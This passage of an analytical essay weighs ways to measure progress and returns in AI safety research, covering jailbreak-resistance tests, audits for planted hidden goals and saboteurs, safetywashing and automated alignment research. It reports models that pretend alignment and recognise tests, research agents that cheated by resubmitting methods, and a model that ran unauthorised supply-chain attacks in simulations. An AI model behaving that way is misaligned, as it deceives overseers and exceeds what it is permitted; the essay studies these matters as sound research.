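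They argue that progress towards one aim can set back another. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up helps with misinformation, and so with social judiciousness. But it also makes the model more competent, and a misaligned model with a better grasp of its situation could deceive its overseers more effectively. Someone worried about takeover may therefore object unless other safeguards come with it.

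Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several aims, such as filtering training data or having outsiders test models, and the two Singapore documents contain many such projects. One could therefore object that the aims rarely conflict. But Jha and colleagues think that even outside testing can hide a conflict, because a regulator could order checks for demographic bias when the main worry is whether a model can copy itself, or the reverse.

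That example shows a risk of confusion more than a conflict between aims, since a regulator could order both checks. Jha and colleagues show that the aims can conflict, but don't measure how often. They suggest finding out, for instance by testing whether methods that reduce false statements also make models better at scheming. Until someone finds out, an analyst should measure agreement separately for each aim.

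They advise conferences to use separate submission categories and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, so that experts judge work they understand. Reviewers within each category would then probably agree more, even if the groups disagreed with each other as much as before, so anyone tracking kappa over time would have to keep pairing some reviewers from different categories.

Some alignment researchers think that people who focus on consensus misread Kuhn. In their view, a paradigm forms only when one group solves a problem that the others already recognise as important, as Franklin did with the Leyden jar, not when rival groups explain their outlooks to one another until everyone accepts a compromise. They therefore advise researchers to find out which problems rival groups consider important and then work on those problems using their own methods.

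On this view, a more demanding measure would be to ask each school for the five problems it most wants solved, wait a few years, and count the results that at least one rival school accepts as a solution or a major advance. A field whose schools have nearly identical agendas could still score zero. This seems a better indicator of a paradigm than overlap between lists, because it requires a result and not just a shared vocabulary.

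Agreement may be a slow signal, though. Some of the systems that most worry alignment researchers don't exist yet, and researchers disagree about how much experiments on current models reveal about more capable ones. A result that one school considers a solution may look irrelevant to another until someone builds the system in question. In an ordinary science, experiments would eventually settle such disagreements, but here the decisive experiment could come too late to be useful.

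Others don't want alignment to have a single paradigm, at least for now. They point out that the field exists to solve a practical problem, while Kuhn was describing sciences that try to explain nature. Alignment research needs an account of what future AI systems will be like, an account of what it means for them to behave well, and a way to make them behave that way. These researchers would rather develop and compare several versions of each, because settling on one too early could build a wrong assumption into everyone's work.

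One critic replied that dividing the field into these three questions is itself an attempt to give it a flexible paradigm. That seems fair, and it suggests how to measure agreement in a field that deliberately pursues several approaches. Researchers would agree on the questions and on how to compare the answers, but two papers would rarely use the same method. An analyst who looked only at methods would mistake such a field for a pre-paradigmatic one.

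Researchers can also agree and be wrong. One check is to look at results from five or ten years ago that researchers now regard as progress, and see how the field rated those results at the time. If the early ratings were poor guides, current agreement is weak evidence that the field is working on the right problems. This check is only now becoming possible for AI safety, because few of its papers are that old.

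## Comparing results with effort

A field could have many papers, good supervisors and a shared list of problems even if each extra researcher achieved less than the one before. The most direct test of returns is to divide results by effort and track the ratio over time. This requires a consistent measure of results, which AI safety mostly lacks.

### Research productivity

Economists have done this calculation for computer chips, crop yields and medical progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

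research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers, which is roughly the number of such workers the money could have paid for. Spending on equipment therefore counts as effort, and lower-paid researchers add less to the total than higher-paid ones.

For chips, the outcome is the number of transistors, which doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. The 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of about 40 firms and finds that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate of the outcome stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

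The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. Productivity falls by a factor of 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26 on the broadest. Counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues worry most about missing some of the early effort, which would make productivity seem to fall faster than it did. AI safety probably has the opposite problem, because headcounts miss many of the newest researchers and so make the fall look too slow.

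A fall in research productivity doesn't show that a field is saturating. On the logistic returns curve, the growth rate of progress per unit of effort is s(1 − R/K), which falls from the very first unit. For the earlier example, with K = 100 and s = 0.1, the figures are:

| Progress so far, R | Research productivity | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
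| 70 | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The marginal return equals research productivity multiplied by the current level of the outcome. The number of transistors on a chip grew so fast that the marginal return rose by about 28% a year even as research productivity fell.

For AI safety, the calculation would take five steps:

1. Choose an outcome and its unit before looking at the data.
2. Run one fixed version of the test on both old and new models.
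3. Estimate how much of the improvement came from models becoming more capable in general, and remove it.
4. Add up the effort of everyone who worked towards the outcome, allowing for the delay before developers use new research.
5. Compare the gain per unit of effort in at least two periods, which takes at least three measurements of the outcome.

### Compliance with written rules

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, so one possible measure of results is how often the models follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the company's rules. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

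All six models answered the same prompts, and the same AI graded them, which makes this the most consistent series available. But it covers less than two years of releases, and OpenAI changed the rules after training the older models, so some of the increase comes from that change. The prompts also describe everyday situations and aren't designed to trick the model.

These scores can't show whether compliance has levelled off. With 596 prompts, the difference between two scores near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points from chance alone, as large as the drop from 89% to 87%. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, compliance rose by about a quarter, while the failure rate fell by about 60%.

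*SpecEval* (2025) provides an outside check of 16 models, using 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it doesn't track results over time. A model may also score high on a test that leaves out important rules. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.3 Codex don't clearly cover whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

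Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", so it built harder ones from cases its models still got wrong. Tests built this way are useful for finding problems but measure progress poorly, because a model's mistakes vary somewhat from run to run. A new model will tend to do better on prompts chosen because the old one failed them, even if the two are equally good.

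### Resistance to adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures resistance to jailbreaks by how long an expert takes to find a universal one. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

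Expert time has no upper limit, unlike a percentage. But two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and saw much less progress in other subjects.

Testing each new model with the same old attacks takes less work. *JailMeter* (2026) did this with Llama and GPT models and found that attacks succeeded less often on newer ones, but this may be because developers had blocked those particular attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) instead searched for new attacks on each generation of Google's Gemma models. These attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Three runs per model are weak evidence about the exact pattern, but the attacks succeeded most often on Gemma 3 in every run.

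Harmful attacks found on one generation worked on another only 1.4–7.9% of the time. A fixed set of old attacks could therefore make almost any new generation look safe, even one that is easier to break.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could start a proper series of results, since its standard prompts and grading are meant to stay comparable between releases. It is too new to show a trend over several years.

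### Success at finding planted flaws

To test methods for inspecting models, researchers deliberately train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether an investigator can find it. They know the right answer, which is rare in AI safety. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when many agents pooled their findings. Later, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an AI agent examined five models. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the other two.

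The later test was probably much easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the rise from 42% to three out of three may overstate the progress.

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a fixed test, with 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Success varies greatly with how the behaviour was trained in, so anyone building a series of results would have to keep the same mix of models. Scoring is also fairly generous. According to Anthropic, an agent can submit up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

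An AI investigator will also improve whenever developers release a better model to run it. Testing new inspection tools with an old investigator would show how much the tools themselves had improved.

So none of these three outcomes has been measured consistently over several years, and other outcomes may be getting worse. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. An analyst who picked outcomes after seeing the results could easily make the field seem to be succeeding or failing.

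### Benchmarks that track capability

Even with a long series of results, we may credit safety researchers with someone else's work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

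| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
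| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could raise many of its "safety" scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress.

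Changes in model capability can bias a returns calculation in either direction. With TruthfulQA, the calculation would credit safety research with gains that came from bigger models. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, so safety researchers could be doing a lot of good and still only keep the score steady.

One correction is to compare models of similar capability from different years. Suppose a safety score rises from 60 to 80, and the pattern among older models predicts 75 for a model as capable as the new one. That leaves only 5 of the 20 points to attribute to new safety research. This correction may give safety research too little credit, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Some of the apparent effect of capability would then come from safety work.

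Later studies support the general warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One popular bias test, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

The scoring method can matter as much as the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

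Jailbreak resistance still seems to be mostly separate from capability. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, which seemed to depend mainly on how much effort developers put into defences. *JailMeter* found an exception among small models, which sometimes resist attacks because they can't follow complicated instructions, including malicious ones.

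### Whether progress keeps up with the stakes

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 couldn't.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a similar view of the whole field in the March 2026 essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. Barak thinks more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack remain unsolved. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate Barak's intuitions rather than data.

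A hypothetical example shows how both halves of this view can be true. If a model's failure rate falls from 28% to 11% while people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of failures still rises almost fourfold. If the tasks also matter more, the harm grows even faster. Researchers may therefore be getting more progress from each unit of effort while the problem grows, so the share still unsolved doesn't shrink.

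One sign Barak finds very encouraging is that alignment has kept improving even after models passed the level at which people could reliably supervise them. This is partly because models don't show much scheming or collusion, so they can monitor one another.

Some researchers are more pessimistic about the same improvements because they think current methods mostly suppress the visible signs of misalignment and leave its causes in place. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and no existing method can reliably distinguish an aligned model from a capable one that is pretending to be aligned. If these researchers are right, scores for good behaviour could approach their ceiling while the field is still pre-threshold on the problem that matters most.

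Test scores make it hard to either rule out or support the claim that a model is pretending to be aligned, because an aligned model would get the same scores. Barak accepts part of the argument, warning that if models did become schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. Planting flaws in a model helps somewhat, since researchers then know what it is hiding, but a flaw trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

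### A misleading elasticity

When there is no good series of outcomes, paper counts are an imperfect substitute. At the three main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, a growth rate of about 2.7-fold a year. The number of people at dedicated safety organisations grew by about 21% a year.

Economists would compare these growth rates with an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in input. For large changes, it is the ratio of the logarithms:

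ln(2.7) / ln(1.21) ≈ 5.2

An elasticity of 1 means that output grows in proportion to effort, and an elasticity above 1 suggests increasing returns. Taken literally, an elasticity of 5.2 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the number of papers by about 37, which would put AI safety on a very steep part of its curve.

The figure is spurious, mainly because the two growth rates describe different people. Researchers outside the dedicated organisations wrote most of the papers, but the headcount leaves them out. The elasticity would be about 1.1 if the number of people doing the work grew 2.5-fold a year, and about 0.9 if it grew threefold. Nobody knows the true growth rate well enough to say whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

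Even with better data on effort, counting papers would not measure results. If researchers split the same findings into twice as many papers, the elasticity would rise with no extra progress. Problems with the effort data and the paper count are both hard to see in the final number, which looks like a precise measurement of returns.

### Counting AI labour

AI systems now do some of the research, which makes effort harder to define and count. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an AI research agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers running the agent's model, but not the computers it uses for experiments.

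Suppose a team of ten people adds 100 such agents and its results double. The same event can look like increasing or diminishing returns:

| Measure of effort | Before | After | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 10 | Undefined, because effort hasn't changed |
| Hourly cost divided by the human wage | 10 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| Hours of human and AI work per hour | 10 | 110 | 0.3 |

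A funder should probably measure effort by cost, as Bloom and colleagues do, and include computing power. But if AI labour becomes cheaper every year, results per dollar will rise even when the research is getting harder. Valuing AI labour of the same quality at a constant price would separate the two effects. An analyst should also report human hours, since the people who can direct AI agents and check their work may remain scarce even if the agents are cheap.

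### Automated alignment research

The August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is also one of the few to measure both effort and results. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten known alignment failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and obedience to jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its score on three to five safety benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

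The best-scoring methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents probably hadn't just learned to pass particular tests.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 for that time, plus computing, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

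Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from cheating.

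In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a behaviour test covering the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

How we measure effort partly determines whether such work moves the field along its returns curve or changes the curve. If we measure effort in hours of work, human or AI, the agents add a lot of effort and move the field along the existing curve. If we measure it in money, each dollar now buys more work, so the curve becomes steeper.

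A higher ceiling would be a bigger change, because agents could then solve problems that no amount of human effort could. The results show little sign of that. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one known approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Two other agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. They did at least as well on the benchmarks, but on a separate test of behaviour, one did much better and the other did worse.

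The agents seemed to benefit from earlier results, as we would expect of researchers in an accelerating field. In tests on sycophancy, they achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with a review of earlier research and 20.7% without one. They achieved 23.3% when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each comparison used only one run per condition, so this evidence is only suggestive.

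Automation could also move some problems further along the curve than others. Agents need a score to improve, so they may quickly fix the failures that have good benchmarks but make little progress on the rest. Chen and colleagues also worry that some serious failures will appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Barak expects AI to help with the many rounds of experiments that alignment needs, but says it "will not be a magic bullet".

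Automated research makes it possible to measure part of a returns curve directly, which has never been practical with human researchers. Someone could give the same problem to 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, repeat each run several times, and check the best methods on fresh tests so that luck doesn't favour the larger teams. Plotting improvement against total agent-hours would then show that part of the curve.

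## Separating outside causes from the field's own momentum

Most indicators can rise for reasons unrelated to what an extra researcher achieves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people heard about the risks of AI, and some of them presumably started writing safety papers. That would have raised the paper count even if returns on safety research had been falling.

An outside cause is something that moves an indicator without any change in the field's own returns. Seven could matter for AI safety:

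| Outside cause | Indicators it distorts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of machine learning | Papers, citations, co-authorship | Every topic gets more papers, more citations and larger teams |
| Public attention after ChatGPT | Papers, newcomers, acceptance rates of fellowships | People try the topic because it is in the news, and may soon leave |
| A few large funders | Headcounts, agreement on open problems | One decision creates or ends many posts, and researchers adapt to the funder's priorities |
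| Government institutes | Headcounts, co-authorship | A new institute hires many people at once, some of them from existing groups |
| Commercial demand for reliable models | Papers, test results | Companies pay for research that also improves their products |
| Relabelling | Papers, headcounts | Researchers describe work they were already doing as safety |
| AI-assisted writing | Papers, output per researcher | The same findings become papers faster, or become more papers |

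The growth of machine learning affects more than paper counts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. In all five subfields they compared, academic impact increased, ideas spread faster and collaboration networks became more complex. If safety papers also now get more citations or have more authors, that alone isn't a sign that the field is accelerating.

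### AI-assisted writing and the arXiv limit

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Growth therefore went from about 10% a year to 40% a year. Gault (2026) writes that computer science submissions rose sixfold in the last two years, while Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, gives that figure for arXiv's AI category alone. Avasthi's version is easier to believe. If computer science had made up even a third of submissions in 2024, sixfold growth would have taken it past arXiv's entire total for September 2026.

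Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at once. It had complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which relies on volunteers.

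So far the limit hasn't reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One possible reason, Avasthi points out, is that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

Anyone counting safety preprints should still treat October 2026 as a break in the series, because authors may now hold papers back, merge them or post them elsewhere. A dip after that date would be poor evidence of saturation. An earlier rule may matter more for AI safety, where a lot of writing sets out problems and agendas. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.

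Estimates of how much AI tools raise output vary widely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024. On arXiv, those who began using language models increased their output by 36.2% relative to those who didn't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that Renault and colleagues dispute this figure. It depends on counting an author as an adopter from the first paper that a detector flags, and authors whose output is already rising are more likely to have a paper flagged. Renault and colleagues found similar increases even in simulations where language models had no effect.

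*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a smaller figure for US federal grants that started in 2023 or 2024. Grants from the National Institutes of Health with high AI involvement produced about 5% more publications than those with low involvement. National Science Foundation grants showed no detectable difference.

Even if every AI safety author had gained the full 36%, the highest of these estimates, that would explain only a 1.4-fold rise in papers, and the actual rise between 2023 and 2025 was 7.4-fold. The effect could be much larger now, though, because these data mostly come from before AI agents could run experiments and draft whole papers.

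### Splitting growth into parts

The simplest correction is arithmetic. The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers multiplied by safety's share of them, so growth in the first is the product of growth in the other two. For the three main machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,619 | 12,249 | 1.85-fold |
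| Safety's share | 1.53% | 6.07% | 3.98-fold |
| Safety papers | 101 | 744 | 7.37-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add instead of multiplying, the growth of conferences accounts for 31% of the growth in safety papers, and the rise in safety's share of papers accounts for 69%. The split is nearly the same for the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, where safety papers rose 8.0-fold as accepted papers rose 1.88-fold and safety's share of them rose 4.3-fold.

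Using the share removes the effect of anything that influences all topics equally, including AI-assisted writing if safety researchers use it as much as everyone else. It doesn't remove the effect of the boom in language models, which probably favoured safety over topics such as optimisation theory. An analyst could deal with this by splitting the share again, into the share of papers about language models and safety's share of those.

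Suppose language-model papers grew from 10% to 40% of all papers, and 12% of them were about safety throughout. Safety's share of all papers would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%. That fourfold rise is about as large as the real one, and it would happen without any change in how interested language-model researchers are in safety.

The data for this second split would be easy to collect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified generative AI papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". Of 9,439 such papers from five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, 1,178 (12.5%) were about safety or reliability. That definition is broad and the sample covers only eleven institutions, so the 12.5% shouldn't be used directly in the calculation. A yearly share based on one of the narrower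 definitions would show how much of safety's rise came from the language-model boom.

### Comparing safety with AI ethics

Another way to remove outside causes is to compare safety with a field that went through the same events. AI ethics is the obvious candidate because its researchers publish at many of the same conferences, use the same writing tools and also work on harm from AI. In *Whose Safety?*, the ethics share of accepted papers rose only 1.3-fold from 2020 to 2025, while the safety share rose 13-fold, so safety grew by a factor of about ten relative to ethics.

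So the growth of machine learning and a general interest in AI's harms can't explain most of safety's rise. This comparison assumes that the safety boom didn't affect ethics research, but it may have. Some critics quoted by Roytburg and Miller argue that safety diverts talent, funding and attention from ethics. If they are right, ethics would have grown faster without safety, and the factor of ten is too high. Suppose 300 of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025 came from people who would otherwise have written ethics papers. If they had, there would have been 982 safety papers and 1,513 ethics papers, and safety would have outgrown ethics by a factor of six.

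Such switching would be easy, because about half of the authors with more than one paper in Roytburg and Miller's collection already work across both topics. An author can also move a paper from the ethics count to the safety count by changing only its framing. *Whose Safety?* normally puts research on social bias in language models under ethics, but counts it as safety if the paper treats bias mainly as a problem for guardrails or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

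The two fields also didn't go through quite the same events. Strauss and colleagues found that research at the big AI companies increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias. Commercial demand therefore seems to have pushed the two fields in opposite directions. Ethics was also older and larger, and a small field can multiply its papers more easily.

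It would be better to use several comparison topics, including some unrelated to safety that boomed along with language models, such as code generation. An analyst could also combine the topics into an artificial comparison field, weighted to match safety's path before ChatGPT. The match would be loose because the three main conferences accepted only 26 to 48 safety papers a year from 2020 to 2022.

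Separating out the effect of commercial demand requires comparing different kinds of safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. The largest group, with 39% of the papers, was about improving training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful.

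Delaney and colleagues expected incentives to stay weak in three areas: safety by design, interactions between several AI systems, and building models with deliberate flaws to study. Three of the 80 papers were in these areas. If such areas have since grown as fast as training on human feedback, commercial demand is probably not the main cause of safety's growth. If they have barely grown, commercial demand could be the main cause, or these areas could just be harder to work on.

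### Who writes the papers

At the three main conferences, the number of safety papers backed by a known safety organisation or funder increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, from 5 to 150. The number without such backing increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804, counting only those whose full text was available. The search for backers probably missed about 10% of the organisations, but correcting for this would raise the backed share in 2026 only from 16% to 17%.

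This makes it unlikely that safety funders produced most of the growth directly. It also gives a rough lower limit on the field's rise. Even without any of the outside papers, safety would have gone from about 0.2% of accepted papers in 2019 to 1.3% in 2026. (The 2019 figure rests on five papers, so the sevenfold increase could easily be five or ten.)

Funding is very concentrated among the roughly 600 safety papers with a known backer. Across all years, authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of them, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Those 120 are a fifth of the papers with a known backer but about 5% of all safety papers. If Open Philanthropy had changed its priorities, the number of papers with a known backer could have dropped sharply, while the total would hardly have changed.

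An analyst can recalculate each indicator without the papers and people that a given funder supports, then repeat this for each funder. If the trend persists whichever funder is left out, no single funder is responsible for it. This check will miss indirect support, because a funder may pay for a fellowship whose fellows never mention that funder in their papers. MATS, a fellowship programme, was the lead organisation on 48 of the safety papers, more than any other.

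Headcounts at government institutes need a similar check. If an institute hires 50 people but 30 of them come from other safety groups, total effort rises by only 20 people, plus any replacements those groups hire.

The 804 outside papers are harder to interpret. Their authors may have come because safety researchers had produced methods worth using, or because the topic was fashionable and language models were easy to study. To tell these apart, it would help to check whether an outsider's first safety paper depends on an earlier safety result, rather than only mentioning one, and whether the outsider writes a second safety paper within a few years. Both should be more common among people who came for the methods.

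### Testing for relabelling

Some of those outsiders may not have changed their research at all. The nanotechnology case, where promoters had reason to present a mix of materials research as one field, shows how this can happen when funding depends on a label.

Both conference counts apply one classifier with one definition to every year. This removes the crudest kind of relabelling, in which a paper counts as safety research just because its author listed "safety" as a keyword. The growth doesn't seem to come from authors adding a sentence about safety to unrelated papers either. If many did so, papers in which safety is a side note should have multiplied, but the steady gap between the two readings in *Whose Safety?* suggests that they didn't.

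Authors could still mislead the classifier by reframing a whole abstract. To test for that, an analyst could delete the sentences about motivation from each abstract and classify the paper again on its method and results alone. If the share of papers that count as safety only with their motivation included is rising, relabelling is rising too. A separate count of all attacks on models in every year, whatever the target, would show how much growth the adversarial robustness rule creates.

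The alternative is to trace what authors did before:

1. Take a random sample of people whose first safety paper appeared in a given year.
2. Collect everything they published in the three years before it.
3. Have two people compare the problem, method and data in the old and new papers, without seeing each other's answers.
4. Record whether the author kept the same problem and method, took an old method to a new problem, or changed both.

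Only researchers who kept both their old skills and their old problem are relabelling their work. Someone who spent years attacking image classifiers and now looks for jailbreaks is applying old skills to a new problem, which may be one of the easiest ways for a field to gain expertise.

Word counts can replace some of the slow work of reading the papers. Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, grouped the terms in the titles of nanotechnology papers and traced them to parent disciplines such as applied physics, materials science and analytical chemistry. Even papers in journals devoted to nanotechnology were closest to condensed matter and applied physics. The same analysis could trace AI safety papers to the parts of machine learning they come from. It could not easily distinguish relabelling from a real change of problem, because the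 words for the method stay the same in both cases.

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 0.96% in 2022 to 8.34% in 2026. For relabelling to explain the whole rise, almost nine in ten of the 2026 safety papers would have to be relabelled work, even if nobody relabelled anything in 2022.

### Using a change in funding as an experiment

All these corrections compare things that differ in many ways at once. A sudden change in funding can give a clearer answer if it happens for reasons unrelated to how the research is going, which economists call a natural experiment. If a funder leaves because it thinks a research area has run out of good projects, the drop in output that follows may come from the lack of projects rather than the lack of money.

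The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is close to an ideal test case, because FTX's charitable fund had supported AI safety projects and those projects did nothing to cause the collapse. But ChatGPT came out the same month, so comparing the field before and after would mix the effects of the two events. Comparing groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that didn't would mostly solve this, because ChatGPT affected both.

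Here is how the calculation would work with invented numbers. Forty groups lose half their budgets, and over the next two years their output falls from 100 papers to 70. Forty similar groups with other funders go from 100 papers to 110. The first set would presumably also have reached 110, so halving effort reduced output by 36%. The elasticity is

ln(70/110) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.65

This is below 1, which suggests diminishing returns.

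Even a clean result would describe returns inside research groups, which may differ from returns across the field. If people who lost their jobs moved to the comparison groups, those groups' output would rise and the loss would look larger than it was.

Studies of AI safety that use a funding change in this way are hard to find. Funders could run a similar study by comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one. The two groups should be about equally promising, so later differences between them would come mainly from the money. Funders would need to keep their scores and track the people they turned down.

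### When outside attention changes the returns

Removing the effects of outside causes can also hide the acceleration an analyst is looking for. saulius blamed low early returns partly on a lack of public awareness and mentors. Attention directly raises awareness and brings in people who may eventually become mentors. If that is how a field gets past its threshold, subtracting the growth that came from attention would make an accelerating field look as if it hadn't taken off yet.

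The growth of machine learning raises the same difficulty. In 2021 Arepo placed AI research at the far left of the curve because nobody was building anything like dangerous AI. Since then, developers have built models that deceive people and break into computer systems, so researchers can run experiments that used to be impossible. By the definition above, a change that makes research more productive isn't an outside cause, even when it comes from outside the field. Statisticians similarly warn about controlling for a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect.

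How an analyst should treat the attention therefore depends on what it did. If it led people to turn the same findings into more papers, it only affected the measurement, and the analyst should remove its effect. If it brought in more researchers, it added effort and belongs on the horizontal axis of the returns curve. If it gave each researcher better tools, colleagues or data, it raised the returns and should stay in. ChatGPT probably did all of these, and we can't tell the proportions from paper counts. An analyst should publish the 7.4-fold and fourfold rises side by side and explain what the smaller figure leaves out.

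A field's growth after public attention fades would be more informative. In Bettencourt and colleagues' contact model, a topic keeps spreading without further help if each researcher brings in more than one successor. A field that has reached that rate should keep growing after news coverage fades, while one that depended on the coverage should shrink. Cold fusion had enormous publicity but never became a connected field, whereas H5N1 influenza research, which public alarm seemed to be driving, kept growing.

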